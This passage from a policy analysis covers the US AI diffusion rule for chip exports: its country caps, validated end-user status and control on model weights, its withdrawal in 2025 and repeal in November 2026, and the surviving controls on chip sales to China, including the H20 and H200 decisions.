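Companies from anywhere except the embargoed countries and Macau could apply for national status, but they needed a separate authorisation for each country where they operated. Each company's allocation started at 40,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2025. It rose by 20,000 a quarter to 120,000 a year later, then by 50,000 a quarter until it reached 320,000 at the start of 2027, and stayed there throughout 2027.

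These allocations were separate from the country's cap, so the cap did not really limit how much computing power a country could have. A country with five approved companies could have had 1.6 million H100s in 2027 on top of its 50,000. The cap limited sales to buyers whom BIS had not vetted, which gave those buyers a strong reason to apply for approval.

BIS set the national allocations to stay about 12 months behind the clusters it expected developers to need for the most advanced models, so the allocations depended on a forecast. The allocation grew eightfold in two years, doubling every eight months, whereas Ansari estimates that frontier training compute has doubled about every six months. The two rates are not directly comparable, because developers can also increase training compute by running their clusters for longer or more efficiently. But if clusters had grown faster than BIS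 expected, the approved companies would have fallen more than a year behind without BIS intending it. The rule gave no figures beyond 2027 and left them to an annual review, so BIS would have had to keep its forecast up to date.

The security conditions for both kinds of status were demanding. They included:

- compliance with FedRAMP High, a strict federal security standard for cloud services, which an accredited outside assessor had to confirm every year
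- no windows in the core server areas, and either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time
- background checks that kept anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country from entering the data centre unescorted
- no dependence on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in embargoed countries
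- a secure chain of custody for chips in transit, and a report to BIS within 30 days if any went missing.

The rule was inconsistent about the role of governments in national status. The guidelines required an arrangement between the United States and the company's government for eligibility, but the section on applications provided only that the United States might seek assurances.

### A Polish firm that wants 20,000 H100s

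If a Polish cloud company had wanted to buy 20,000 H100s, its order would have come to 20,000 × 15,800 = 316 million TPP (total processing performance). Under the small-order exemption, it could have bought only 1,700 chips a year, so the full order would have taken almost 12 years.

The company could apply for a licence. The order would take up 40 percent of Poland's cap, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presumably approve it if the company applied early. But if BIS had already licensed more than 30,000 H100s for other Polish buyers, it would refuse at least part of the order. The company could check beforehand on the web page *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, where BIS planned to show how much of each country's cap it had licensed. The company could also ask the Polish government to give the US government the assurances that might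 double the cap to 100,000.

National validated end-user status would give the company more than enough chips, since the allocation for the second quarter of 2025 was already 60,000 H100s. The company would not have to compete for chips under Poland's cap. But it would have to meet the security conditions, replace any Chinese networking equipment it depended on and give BIS a list of its customers. Applying makes sense for a company that plans to keep growing, but is a lot of work for a single order.

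The company might also rent the computing power from an American cloud provider with universal status. If the provider put all 20,000 chips in Poland, it would need to own the equivalent of at least 286,000 H100s in total to stay within the 7 percent limit. Only a very large provider could do this, so the rule would have favoured the biggest American cloud companies in middle-group countries. A smaller provider could still rent out chips in a US data centre.

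Once it had the chips, the company could run AI services and train most models. At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, 20,000 H100s would perform 10^26 operations in about five months. But a validated end user could not train a closed-weight model with that much computation in Poland without permission from BIS, and a provider with universal status could not rent the company chips to do so either. The rule had no such general ban for companies with an ordinary licence, though BIS could attach conditions to the licence.

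### The control on model weights

Limits on chips would achieve little if a hostile government could copy a finished model. The diffusion rule therefore created the first American export control on model weights, under a new category, 4E091. It covered the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published them.

Order 14110 used the same number, but under the diffusion rule a developer could train the model without telling BIS and might instead need a licence to send a copy of the weights abroad. The total included fine-tuning but not collecting and preparing the training data. That exclusion might have covered the answers a model generates for its own reinforcement learning. If so, the lab in the earlier example would have remained just below the threshold, at 9.6 × 10^25.

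BIS exempted all published weights. It judged that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being, and it knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Users could also train a published model further, with up to 2 × 10^25 additional operations and sometimes more, without bringing it under the control.

Closed models less capable than the best published model were also exempt, because there would be little reason to steal them. The threshold could therefore rise without a new rule. Each time somebody published a more capable model, the threshold would become the number of operations needed to train a model that did equally well on widely used benchmarks, if that number exceeded 10^26. This was a clever way to keep the rule up to date, and better than a fixed number that would eventually cover obsolete models. But it also meant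 that a Chinese lab could loosen the American control by publishing a good model. And because the threshold could only rise, the rule had no similar way to cover dangerous models that needed less compute.

Companies based in the United States or an allied country could receive covered weights without a licence and store them anywhere outside the embargoed countries and Macau. Outside the allied countries, the storage site had to meet the main security conditions for validated end users. Companies from all other countries needed a licence, which BIS would refuse by default. The Polish company could still use an advanced American model over the internet, because it would send questions and receive answers without holding the weights.

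A developer might try to avoid the control by training its model abroad. To prevent this, BIS wrote a foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to certain goods made in other countries with American technology. The reasoning went in steps:

1. A factory in Taiwan makes an advanced chip using American technology, so American export rules apply to the chip.
2. A company installs such chips in a data centre in, say, Brazil.
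3. The company trains a closed-weight model there with more than 10^26 operations.
4. American export rules then apply to the weights as well, and the company may need a licence from Washington to send them to another country.

Training the model further on other chips would not have removed the control. Since nearly all the best AI chips depend on American technology, BIS claimed authority over almost any closed-weight model of this size, wherever its developer trained it. Enforcing the claim would have been much harder, because anyone with the weight files can copy them in secret.

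American cloud companies were also warned that if they helped a customer from outside the favoured countries train a covered model, even on American soil, they should ask whether the customer intended to take the weights abroad. A provider that ignored the risk might share responsibility for an illegal export.

### What BIS would have learned

The diffusion rule was an export control, but it would also have given the government a good deal of information about the world's computing power. BIS wrote that the worldwide licence requirement would provide "visibility into the locations, end users, and end uses" of advanced chips. It would have received:

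- certifications from the largest allied buyers
- advance notice of small-order shipments from about 200 H100s upwards
- a purchase order and a TPP total with every licence application
- reports from validated end users twice a year on the chips in each data centre, including those they had lost, broken or resold
- lists of current customers from companies with national status.

The rule also gave BIS ways to check some of this. Validated end users had to keep records for five years and allow BIS to make on-site inspections. Applicants for national status had to describe how they could verify that their chips had not left the country, for example by measuring how long a signal takes to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers. These checks would have been a real improvement on the proposed domestic reporting system. Over a few years, they might also have produced a group of auditors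 and data-centre operators used to working to a common standard.

The records would have had large gaps, however. Allied buyers would have had to certify only once, and sellers would have notified the buyer, not BIS, of later shipments, so BIS would not have had a running total for Germany or Japan. BIS also did not plan to count chips that had reached the middle group before 2025. It expected only 800 additional submissions, which seems few for a worldwide licensing system.

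The diffusion rule's most important gap was domestic computing. A company that bought chips in the United States and used them there did not need an export licence. American cloud companies with universal status would have had to report their total computing power, including their domestic clusters, but an AI lab without that status would not. Nobody had to report training runs. If a lab had trained a model with 10^27 operations in Texas and kept the weights there, the rule would not have required it to report anything. BIS could have learned where many of the chips abroad were, but not what American developers were building, which the reporting requirement in Order 14110 was meant to cover.

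### Three dates

The rule took legal effect on 13 January 2025, two days before it appeared in the Federal Register and a week before the change of president. Companies could use some of the new exceptions and authorisations at once, but they did not have to comply with the new restrictions until 15 May 2025. The deadline for meeting the conditions on data-centre security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting was 15 January 2026.

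BIS allowed the delay so that companies could study the rule and comment on it, and the comment period also ended on 15 May. The docket had 67 comments by then (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The delay also gave buyers in countries without earlier controls four more months to order chips without a licence, and it left the new administration to decide whether to enforce the main restrictions. Two days before the May deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce them (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*).

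## How the AI diffusion rule was withdrawn and what was kept

The four-month delay before companies had to comply with the diffusion rule gave its opponents time to lobby an administration that had not written it. The opponents included chip makers, cloud companies and foreign governments, and they outnumbered the rule's defenders.

### The argument over the rule

Nvidia, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, criticized the rule on 13 January 2025, the day BIS released it. Ned Finkle, its vice-president for government affairs, argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness without making the country safer. Before the release, Ken Glueck, an executive at the cloud company Oracle, had written that the rule would shrink the global market for American chip firms by 80 percent and hand it to Chinese competitors. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that BIS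 had rushed the rule out days before a change of president, without meaningful consultation.

The opponents' best argument was that a country that cannot get enough American chips may buy from Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier. Its engineers then learn to write software for Huawei's chips, and the country may not switch back if Washington later lifts the cap. A country that uses American chips depends on American companies for upgrades and support, which gives Washington some influence over how the country uses the chips.

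Microsoft's objection was narrower and harder to answer. In February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, supported the security conditions for data centres but asked the new administration to remove the numerical limits on the middle group. If guards, background checks and annual audits make a data centre in Warsaw secure, it is not obvious why the number of chips inside should matter. BIS answered that limits on quantity would gain time, but that argument holds only if the delay is worth the damage to relations with countries like Poland.

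Those countries were offended. The European Commission said on the day of the release that letting the whole European Union buy chips without limits was in America's own interest. The EU is a single market, but a company might have needed an American licence to move its chips from a data centre in Germany to one in Poland.

Anthropic, an AI developer that buys a great deal of computing power, was the most prominent company on the other side. In April 2025 it publicly supported the rule and asked BIS to lower the limit for the small-order exemption, because smugglers could set up several companies and order just under the limit for each. It also wanted more money for enforcement, and a way for middle-group countries with secure data centres to get more chips through agreements between governments. Nvidia replied that American firms should concentrate on innovation instead of telling tall tales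 about smuggling.

Lennart Heim, a lead author of the 2024 paper on compute governance, defended the rule's logic in an analysis for RAND, a research organisation. He argued that the United States could ask for good security in exchange for chips because buyers had no comparable alternative. This bargaining power would shrink as Chinese chips improved, so he thought it made sense to use it early.

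The dispute therefore depended partly on how many chips China could export, and for 2025 the evidence favoured the rule's defenders. Jeffrey Kessler, whom Trump had appointed to run BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to customers in China. Countries short of American chips would therefore have found few Chinese ones to buy. The opponents' argument is stronger over a longer period, because China can increase production and other countries may still resent the rule.

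Both sides argued mainly about competition with China. Few people publicly advocated slowing the spread of the largest clusters, the part of the rule closest to the insurance argument.

### The announcement of 13 May 2025

BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would rescind the rule. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, it planned to publish a notice in the Federal Register and issue a replacement "in the future". Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* reports that Kessler had instructed BIS staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime.

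BIS gave reasons close to the industry's. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) lists them as damage to American innovation, the burden on companies and harm to diplomatic relations. BIS did not deny the security problem, and on the same day it issued three documents meant to address parts of it.

The first warned companies that using certain Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend models, risked violating American export controls. The second, a policy statement on AI training, reminded exporters that they might need a licence under existing catch-all controls if they knew a customer would use their chips to train AI models. The third advised companies on how to avoid selling to smugglers. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*, exporters should check that a data centre has the infrastructure to run the servers it is ordering,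 and look more closely at any site with more than 10 megawatts of power for advanced chips. Ten megawatts can run roughly 7,000 H100s, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling.

All this was guidance. Under the diffusion rule, an exporter would have had to apply to BIS before a large shipment. After 13 May, the exporter itself had to judge the customer, and BIS would usually learn of a bad judgement only afterwards, if at all.

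### The Gulf agreements

Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement, at the start of a tour of the Gulf. Nvidia said there that it would sell 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, as the first phase of a much larger project. Two days later, Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates presented plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. One-fifth would go to G42, an Emirati company, and the rest to American companies building data centres there.

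The diffusion rule could hardly have accommodated this. Both countries were in the middle group, with a basic cap of 50,000 H100s each, and even American cloud companies with universal status faced the 7 percent limit. To put 400,000 chips in the Emirates, those companies would have needed about 5.7 million in total, and about another 5.7 million for each further year of imports. The president would have found it awkward to promote such a plan in the week his government began enforcing limits that ruled it out. This probably explains some of the timing, although BIS had to act by 15 May anyway.

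Exporters still needed a federal licence to ship the chips after the agreements were announced. This requirement had applied to advanced chips sent to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates since 2023, and O'Melveny advised clients that it would outlast the diffusion rule. In November 2025, six months after the tour, the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of G42 and Humain. A GB300 has more than twice the computing power of an H100, so each company could buy the equivalent of more than 70,000 H100s.

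These first approvals were far smaller than the figures from May and fairly close to what the diffusion rule might have allowed. Under the rule, a company with national validated end-user status could have had 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025. The main change was in who decided and how. The diffusion rule would have given companies a published allocation and list of conditions. After its withdrawal, governments negotiated the quantities and security terms, a process that can be faster and more flexible but is difficult for outsiders to check. A later president could also change the terms for future licences without amending any rule.

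### Eighteen months without a replacement

BIS took 18 months to publish the repeal it had promised, seemingly because it had difficulty deciding what should come next. Slow procedure did not cause the delay, since BIS did not have to take comments first. It issued other rules in the meantime, including its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which changed its policy on chip exports to China.

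In its plans for 2025, BIS said it would rescind "portions" of the diffusion rule and create a more streamlined framework for exporting American AI. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reports that a final rule to do this went to the White House for review on 26 February 2026. BIS withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

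The old text remained in the regulations throughout. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to determine whether the May press release was itself a rule, which would make it subject to the Congressional Review Act. GAO's opinion could matter for a vote in Congress, but it could not make BIS enforce anything. Companies had to guess about compliance, which Pillsbury describes as making "risk-based decisions."

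Companies had to guess about several things because the diffusion rule contained more than restrictions. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists new licence exceptions and revised notification procedures alongside the new controls. It was much less clear what non-enforcement meant for the exceptions than for the restrictions. A company that shipped chips under one of the new exceptions was relying on part of a rule that BIS had disowned, and it could not be certain that BIS would accept this.

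Breaking a rule remains unlawful even if the government promises not to enforce it. The government normally has five years to seek civil penalties, so a company that ignored the worldwide licence requirement in June 2025 could in principle face a claim until June 2030, well into the next presidency. A court would probably be reluctant to punish a company for believing a public announcement, but careful company lawyers would still prefer a repeal.

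### Did foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms need a licence?

The most serious confusion was about a restriction that nobody had meant to withdraw. It arose as follows:

1. In November 2023 BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips going to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. This applied even if the buyer was somewhere else, such as a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore.
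2. The diffusion rule moved this requirement from one section of the export regulations, § 744.23, to another, § 742.6.
3. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule.
4. A seller could therefore argue that the requirement was no longer in the old section, and that BIS was not enforcing the change that had put it in the new one.

Holland & Knight (2026) report that BIS received questions about whether the 2023 requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026, more than a year after announcing the rollback, BIS issued guidance that the requirement had never stopped applying. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) treats the guidance as resolving an ambiguity that the rollback had created.

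BIS had the stronger argument. Its announcement was about the new restrictions, and it would have been very strange for BIS to let Chinese firms buy advanced chips abroad on the same day that it warned exporters about diversion to China. O'Melveny had told clients in 2025 that the 2022 and 2023 restrictions remained in place. But if BIS was right, anyone who had sold chips to a Chinese firm's overseas subsidiary without a licence had broken the law, and for a year no official guidance had settled the question. A restriction that BIS meant to keep had become doubtful, even though the ones it meant to drop were still on the books.

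### The rule of November 2026

BIS finally repealed the diffusion rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Most of the new rule deals instead with Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips but could still rent them in data centres abroad, which BIS's 2009 opinion on cloud computing had allowed.

BIS had been working on the remote access rule for some time. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. The immediate pressure came from a scandal involving Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, whom The Information linked to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response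 to the scandal and describes Huang as Nvidia's former chief executive. Because BIS was already working on the rule, the scandal helps to explain why it came out in November, but not the original reasons for it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also mentions predictions of intense scrutiny from Congress. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

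The repeal removed most of what the diffusion rule had added. Gayed (2026) explains the deletions for investors in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, and Morrison Foerster identifies two important parts that BIS kept.

| Part of the diffusion rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips | Removed; licences only for certain countries, buyers and uses |
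| Country caps and small-order exemption | Removed |
| Exception for companies from close allies | Removed |
| Universal and national validated end users | Removed |
| Control on model weights (4E091) and on weights trained abroad | Removed |
| Exception for developing, manufacturing and storing chips | Kept |
| Worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips | Kept |

The exception helps the industry, since chips pass through several countries while companies design, package and test them. The foreign direct product rule matters more, because the diffusion rule had extended it to foreign-made chips regardless of destination. If BIS had returned to the earlier, narrower version, a Taiwanese-made chip bound for a data centre in Brazil might have been outside its authority. The new controls cover data centres worldwide, so they depend heavily on this extension, which came from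 the rule BIS was repealing.

#### Data centres with Chinese customers

A company now needs a licence to export an advanced chip, or transfer it within a foreign country, if it knows the chip will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country. In practice, these are mostly Chinese companies.

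This limit is low by the standards of frontier AI. At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in Order 14110. In a 90-day run they could perform about 2.3 × 10^24, roughly one-fortieth of that threshold. Because the limit is on computing power, a data centre using chips four times as powerful as an H100 would reach it with 190 of them.

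BIS closed some of the obvious ways around the threshold. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. An operator that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence if it later rents them to a Chinese firm, even if it had no part in the original export. The control also still applies if an exporter builds the chips into a foreign-made server. BIS will decide licence applications case by case.

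Suppose that a Malaysian data centre with 10,000 H100s was already renting 2,000 of them to a Chinese developer before the rule came out. Those 2,000 chips total 31.6 million TPP, well over the limit. To keep the customer, the operator must get a licence by 17 February 2027, or it may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about such existing arrangements contestable, understandably, since BIS had said for years that renting out computing power was not an export. BIS can plausibly treat a new use of a chip as a new transfer, but this operator is using its chips as it did before the rule.

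The control has at least two weak points. A Chinese firm could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres without crossing the threshold at any of them. This would work poorly for training one large model, which needs fast links between chips, but it might work well for running a finished model for many users. BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. Those companies can use the same chips to train language models, and the data centre operator may not be able to tell which they are doing.

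#### Five more countries

BIS also restored the earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that chips would end up in China. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes a booming data-centre industry in the four Southeast Asian countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

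Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need these licences if the exporter reports the shipments. Gayed gives the first monthly reporting date as 1 December 2026. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Singapore as fast as it can buy chips, while a local competitor has to apply for a licence.

All five countries had been in the diffusion rule's middle group, and in some ways they were worse off in November 2026 than they would have been under that rule. They no longer faced a cap, but they had also lost the small-order exemption, which would have let a Singaporean company buy 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. The exemption for American companies also favours them more than universal status did, because a Japanese or British cloud company could have applied for universal status.

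For most of the middle group the opposite is true. The Polish company that wanted 20,000 H100s can now buy them without a licence, a security audit or a place under Poland's cap. It has to be careful only about its customers, because the new control applies if it rents more than about 760 of the chips, or 4 percent, to Chinese firms.

The rule also made it harder for chip factories to show that an advanced chip made for a designer in certain countries is not a controlled AI chip. This is meant to stop companies that cannot buy American AI chips from having their own made abroad. Comments on the whole rule are due by 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change some of it.

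### Repeal, replacement or partial return?

The November rule is best described as repealing the diffusion rule's global system while restoring part of its licensing, in fewer places and mainly to keep computing power from China. An exporter faces more enforced restrictions now than it did the day before the rule took effect, because BIS had not been enforcing the diffusion rule at all. Gayed leaves this out in presenting the November rule as one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy, though for companies in Poland or Portugal that description is not much of an exaggeration. The rule is also not the replacement that BIS promised in May 2025, because it sets no general terms for exporting American AI to the rest of the world.

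The diffusion rule did not survive well as law. Its main restrictions were law for 22 months, but BIS never enforced them in that time. The control on model weights is completely gone, along with the 10^26 threshold. The government can still restrict particular models in other ways. Export controls on two of Anthropic's models were in force until July 2026 (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*), while BIS was not enforcing the weights category.

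The system never operated, so it is hard to claim that it provided operating continuity. Reports from validated end users would gradually have shown BIS the world's large clusters outside the closest allies. Instead, BIS has just begun to collect monthly reports on shipments to American companies in five countries. There is also some doubt about how much of the expertise is at BIS, which must now answer companies' questions about the rule. According to the press release from BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release.

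The new rule does better at reflecting current technology. Its threshold is based on the chips a customer can use, so it covers both training and running a model, and no one has to count the operations in a training run. The rule also deals directly with rented computing power, which has become an important way for Chinese firms to get around chip controls. But the threshold is fixed at 12,000,000 TPP, whereas the diffusion rule's allocations and its threshold for model weights had built-in adjustments. As chips improve, smaller groups of them will reach the new threshold.

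A later administration could easily reissue the diffusion rule, but restoring its effects would be much harder. The administration could copy the text from the Federal Register and issue it again without a comment period, and the foreign direct product rule already has the reach it would need. Even without a new rule, the Secretary of Commerce could extend the licence requirement one country at a time. However, the chips that companies have shipped since May 2025 are in foreign data centres, and a new cap would not bring them back. Companies also have less reason to prepare early next time, because those that spent money in early 2025 on meeting the security conditions got nothing for it.

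## Chip controls on China, which survived the same change of president

The AI diffusion rule built on two sets of chip controls that BIS issued in October 2022 and October 2023, aimed mainly at China. The Biden administration issued all three under the same statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Trump's officials abandoned the diffusion rule before its main restrictions took effect, but they kept the older controls, which they have since tightened or loosened at least four times.

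The Act gives chip controls a firmer legal base than the Defense Production Act gave compute reporting. Congress passed it as part of an annual defence act, Trump signed it in August 2018, and it has no expiry date. It authorises BIS to list sensitive goods and require licences for exporting them. BIS also used the Act's exemption from public comment when it relaxed its policy on chips for China in January 2026.

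### What the controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted exports to China of advanced chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment. BIS wanted to slow China's military modernisation and surveillance programmes. It argued that AI models trained on such chips could help China design weapons, including weapons of mass destruction.

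At first, a chip needed a licence only if it both scored at least 4,800 on the measure of processing power that BIS now calls TPP and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, a figure given in ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections, which it could sell to China without a licence.

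The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection-speed test, so any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence. The new rule also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries from which chips might reach China. BIS would normally approve applications for most of those countries, but for China it kept a "presumption of denial", meaning it would refuse a licence unless the applicant gave a very good reason.

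The 2022 chip restrictions took effect two weeks after BIS released them. When companies complained about the haste, BIS answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. The diffusion rule gave companies four months to comply. When Trump returned to office, the 2022 controls had been in force for more than two years, while the diffusion rule was a week old, so the two are not fully comparable. Trump's officials could drop the diffusion rule without lifting any restriction that companies were already obeying, but repealing the older controls would have been an obvious concession to China.

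### The H20 decisions of 2025

After the 2023 rule, Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. Its TPP is about 2,400, half the threshold and less than a sixth of an H100's. But it reads its memory faster than an H100, which makes it good at running trained models.

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip with comparable memory or connection speeds. The government did not need a new regulation to do this. Nvidia expected the decision to cost it up to $5.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments. The Trump administration had made the controls on China stricter than Biden left them, five weeks before it abandoned the worldwide rule.

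The stricter policy lasted about three months. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that the administration then assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of such chips to China. The legal basis for this agreement was doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. But Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and few sales followed.

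### The H200 rule of January 2026

The next concession was much larger. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and that AMD could sell its equivalent, the MI325X, in return for a 25 percent payment to the government. JD Supra describes the BIS rule of 15 January 2026 as implementing this announcement. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory, and is more than six times as powerful as the H20.

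The rule kept the licence requirement but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits closely match the manufacturers' specifications for the chips Trump had named.

| Chip | TPP (rounded) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Review for buyers in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Case by case |
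| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter had to certify that:

- American customers would not have to wait longer for their chips
- sales to China would not take up factory capacity needed for American customers
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau would not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States
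- the buyer would screen its own customers, including those who used the chips remotely
- an independent American laboratory would test a sample from every shipment before it left the country.

The easier review also applied only to chips sent from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to bring the chips to America for testing before shipping them to China. This let the government collect its 25 percent. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that tariffs rose at the same time on chips that met the same performance thresholds. The government probably used an import tariff because the Constitution bans export taxes.

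BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries so, oddly, it treated a company's data centre in Shenzhen more leniently than the same company's data centre in Singapore.

### Licences, shipments and Beijing's refusal

Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS licensed the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that exporters had asked for. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published these figures on 19 November 2026. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the car maker BYD.

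The total is equivalent to at least 880,000 H100s. The diffusion rule would have given a middle-group country like Poland a basic cap of 50,000 over three years, though the cap would not have applied to Polish companies that BIS had vetted in advance. In six months, the administration approved more than 17 times that much computing power for companies in China.

Those four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on export controls, found it "astonishing" that over 30 percent of the chips had gone to companies on the list. But the figures are for approvals, not deliveries. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) adds that some buyers joined the list only after BIS had cleared their licences. Commerce defended its approach by citing the security requirements in the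 January rule.

Far fewer chips seem to have reached users in China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing also required import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

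Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that by November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them in. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips had already cleared US export controls.

At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, Tencent's 150,000 approved chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 20 days, while a company with 10,000 would need almost ten months.

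Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H100- and H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, but was no longer shipping any. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the reports from Hong Kong. Divided among the estimated 600,000 chips in storage, $2.4 billion would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's usual price. Nvidia may have recorded many of the sales in other quarters or not yet recorded them, or the storage estimate may be too high.

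In late 2026, American policy still allows licences for the H200, but Nvidia has stopped shipping it and Beijing is keeping most of the chips out. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) dates China's national policy on building a semiconductor industry to 2014, so Beijing's reluctance to depend on American chips is not just a reaction to recent events. The American controls explain only part of the shortfall.

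### A lasting framework with changing terms

The controls have lasted well as law. They stayed in place when the diffusion rule ended, as Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explained at the time, and exporters still need a licence to send an H200 to China.

The 2022 and 2023 controls are still law, but their severity has been much less stable. BIS can change which chips need a licence and how it judges applications. In April 2025 the administration extended the licence requirement to the H20, and that summer it agreed to grant the licences. In January 2026 it made H200 licences easier to get, and in November it restricted Chinese companies' renting of chips in data centres abroad.

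A framework like this is more useful as insurance than its current severity suggests, because the government can tighten it quickly. BIS could restore the presumption of denial for the H200 by amending a few paragraphs, and it can suspend or revoke existing licences. The H20 decision shows that the government can stop sales of a particular chip almost at once. Reviving Order 14110's quarterly reports would take much longer, because BIS would have to rewrite the rule and teach companies to comply with it.

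Licensing also keeps the government informed when the policy is lenient. Since 2023, exporters have had to identify controlled chips on their invoices and in their electronic export filings. The January 2026 rule also required applicants to list remote users from China and several other countries and describe the security at the buyer's site. In some ways BIS learns more from licensing a sale than from banning it, because a company that expects a refusal may not apply.

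Congress can see some of this information too. The Export Control Reform Act requires Commerce to give licence information to the chairman or senior minority member of a relevant committee on request. *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*, from Congressman Gregory Meeks' office, describes how the two Democrats used this right to ask about the chip sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, released the November figures and called them the most detailed disclosure in the Act's history. The public has learned nothing comparable from the 2024 survey of AI developers.

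But stricter terms would not bring back chips that companies had already shipped, which would have numbered 880,000 if Beijing had let them all in. A lenient period therefore permanently reduces what a later, stricter policy can achieve, and the reduction is greatest if the lenient period comes just before the danger.

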